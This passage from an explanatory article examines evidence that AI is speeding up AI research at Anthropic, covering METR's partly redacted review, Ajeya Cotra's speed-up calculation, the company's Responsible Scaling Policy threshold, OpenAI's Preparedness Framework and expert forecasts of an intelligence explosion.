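A steeper trend line also doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI looked for earlier changes in pace in four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training had not focused on such conditions. A new training method can evidently speed up progress on many benchmarks without any AI system doing the research.

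### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but it had also been growing before October 2025, so it contributed to both the old pace and the new one. The remaining possible causes are better algorithms, better data, more staff, more compute for experiments, and help from AI.

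METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. This view of how the acceleration began fits Todd's earlier argument that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to account for Mythos.

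Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. It was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

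Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, approached the question from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has really doubled the overall pace. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Suppose that training compute and better algorithms used to contribute one unit of progress a year each. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
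2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, AI has to help more and more, so today's figure must be higher still. Cotra suggests about 10 times.

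She finds this surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace, so it can't confirm the doubling. The staff figure comes from the polls that METR considered very weak evidence. Small changes in the result of the first step also make a large difference, because the second step squares that result.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments were 0.5, unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic research, and speeding it up 2.5 or 3 times would require more compute for experiments. So if METR is right about both the size of the speed-up and its cause, either Anthropic's experiments have also grown faster or a shortage of compute holds back research less than some economists feared.

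### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching that threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to compute or other inputs. 80,000 Hours reports that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

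In its public statements, the company did not claim to have reached the threshold. In August it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a September system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model, it found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

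Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it called it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

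METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

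Anthropic's September finding and METR's November finding can both be true. METR had data on later models, and the range for its main estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values above and below 2. The two findings also measure different things, since METR's "about twice" covers the whole acceleration, whatever the cause. On METR's figures, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times what it was.

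The speedup also depends on the baseline. If the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help was 18 index points a year instead of 15.5, a current rate of 28.8 is only 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a factor of 2 is harder to reconcile with its own private doubts. A reader of the public report would reasonably have concluded that the company was clearly below the threshold, when a small change in method could have put it above. By early November, Anthropic had changed its official position, writing in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, since the policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, promised in his statement in ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis,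 including where it stands in relation to the policy.

OpenAI sets different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role to Anthropic's policy. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what the researchers had in 2024. This level is defined by the help researchers get, so a model could reach it without doubling the pace of progress. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

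### Whether the acceleration will continue

A doubled pace is some evidence that each round of improvement can drive the next, but not enough to establish it. METR found one change of slope on the index, where the data look like two straight lines, the second about twice as steep as the first. An intelligence explosion would require the slope to keep increasing, and a year of data from one company can't show that.

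METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered this a significant risk, since further progress could bring still faster acceleration. But it was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside economists cannot check it against their models.

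Cotra and thezvi both consider what would happen if the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Her third step shows that this depends on how fast the speed-up in labour grows. A tenfold speed-up that keeps progress at twice the old pace today would not sustain that pace indefinitely. The speed-up must keep growing just to prevent a slowdown, and grow faster still to produce an explosion. The jump in staff estimates from about 6 to 12 times in a few months would be fast enough under almost any model, if the estimates were reliable.

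Naam reads OpenAI's data on its own research tasks as pointing the other way. If AI were compounding its own progress across the industry, the length of task that OpenAI's systems can complete should have grown faster than it did. But the two sets of data aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figures concern messy internal research, while Anthropic's index consists of well-specified tasks. Both could be accurate for different kinds of work, which would mean that AI is improving models much faster at checkable tasks than at research.

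### What researchers expect

Before companies had much of this data, the main evidence about an intelligence explosion was expert opinion on the argument for one. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the 2022 survey, 54 per cent gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, compared with 51 per cent in 2016.

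The survey answers show that many specialists took the argument seriously long before the recent acceleration, and that about as many did not. They are weaker evidence of whether the argument is right. Only 17 per cent of those invited took part in 2022. Expertise in training neural networks includes little knowledge of how returns to research change over decades, and nobody had measurements to rely on. The question is also conditional, so someone who thought AI would never do nearly all research could still agree with it.

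The answers to such surveys can depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

Forecasts that give a number and a date are more useful because people can check them later. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study that predates METR's work at Anthropic, started from METR's observation that AI could match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. In September 2026, a paper by more than 20 researchers gave mid-2028 as a possible date for automating such projects, based on what it called tentative extrapolations. The Forecasting Research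 Institute, which runs panels of AI experts and practised forecasters, has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts who follow automated research closely seem to have underestimated the speed-up from AI. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who has written a lot about automated AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is far higher, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3. Thezvi also places the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had considered alarmist.

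These misses are a reason to give less weight to confident forecasts of slow progress, but they don't show that the fastest forecasts are right. Someone who always predicts an imminent explosion will also look better than the consensus whenever progress is quick. The experts who changed their minds in November were mostly reacting to the same partly redacted report, so their agreement adds little to METR's judgement.

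Policy advice can be given before there is agreement on the figures. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) quotes Rachel Steratore of RAND, a policy research organisation, who thinks that now is the time to prepare. Regulators would need access to the developers' internal data to find out whether Anthropic's true figure is 1.3 or 3, and so far they have depended on developers inviting them to see it.
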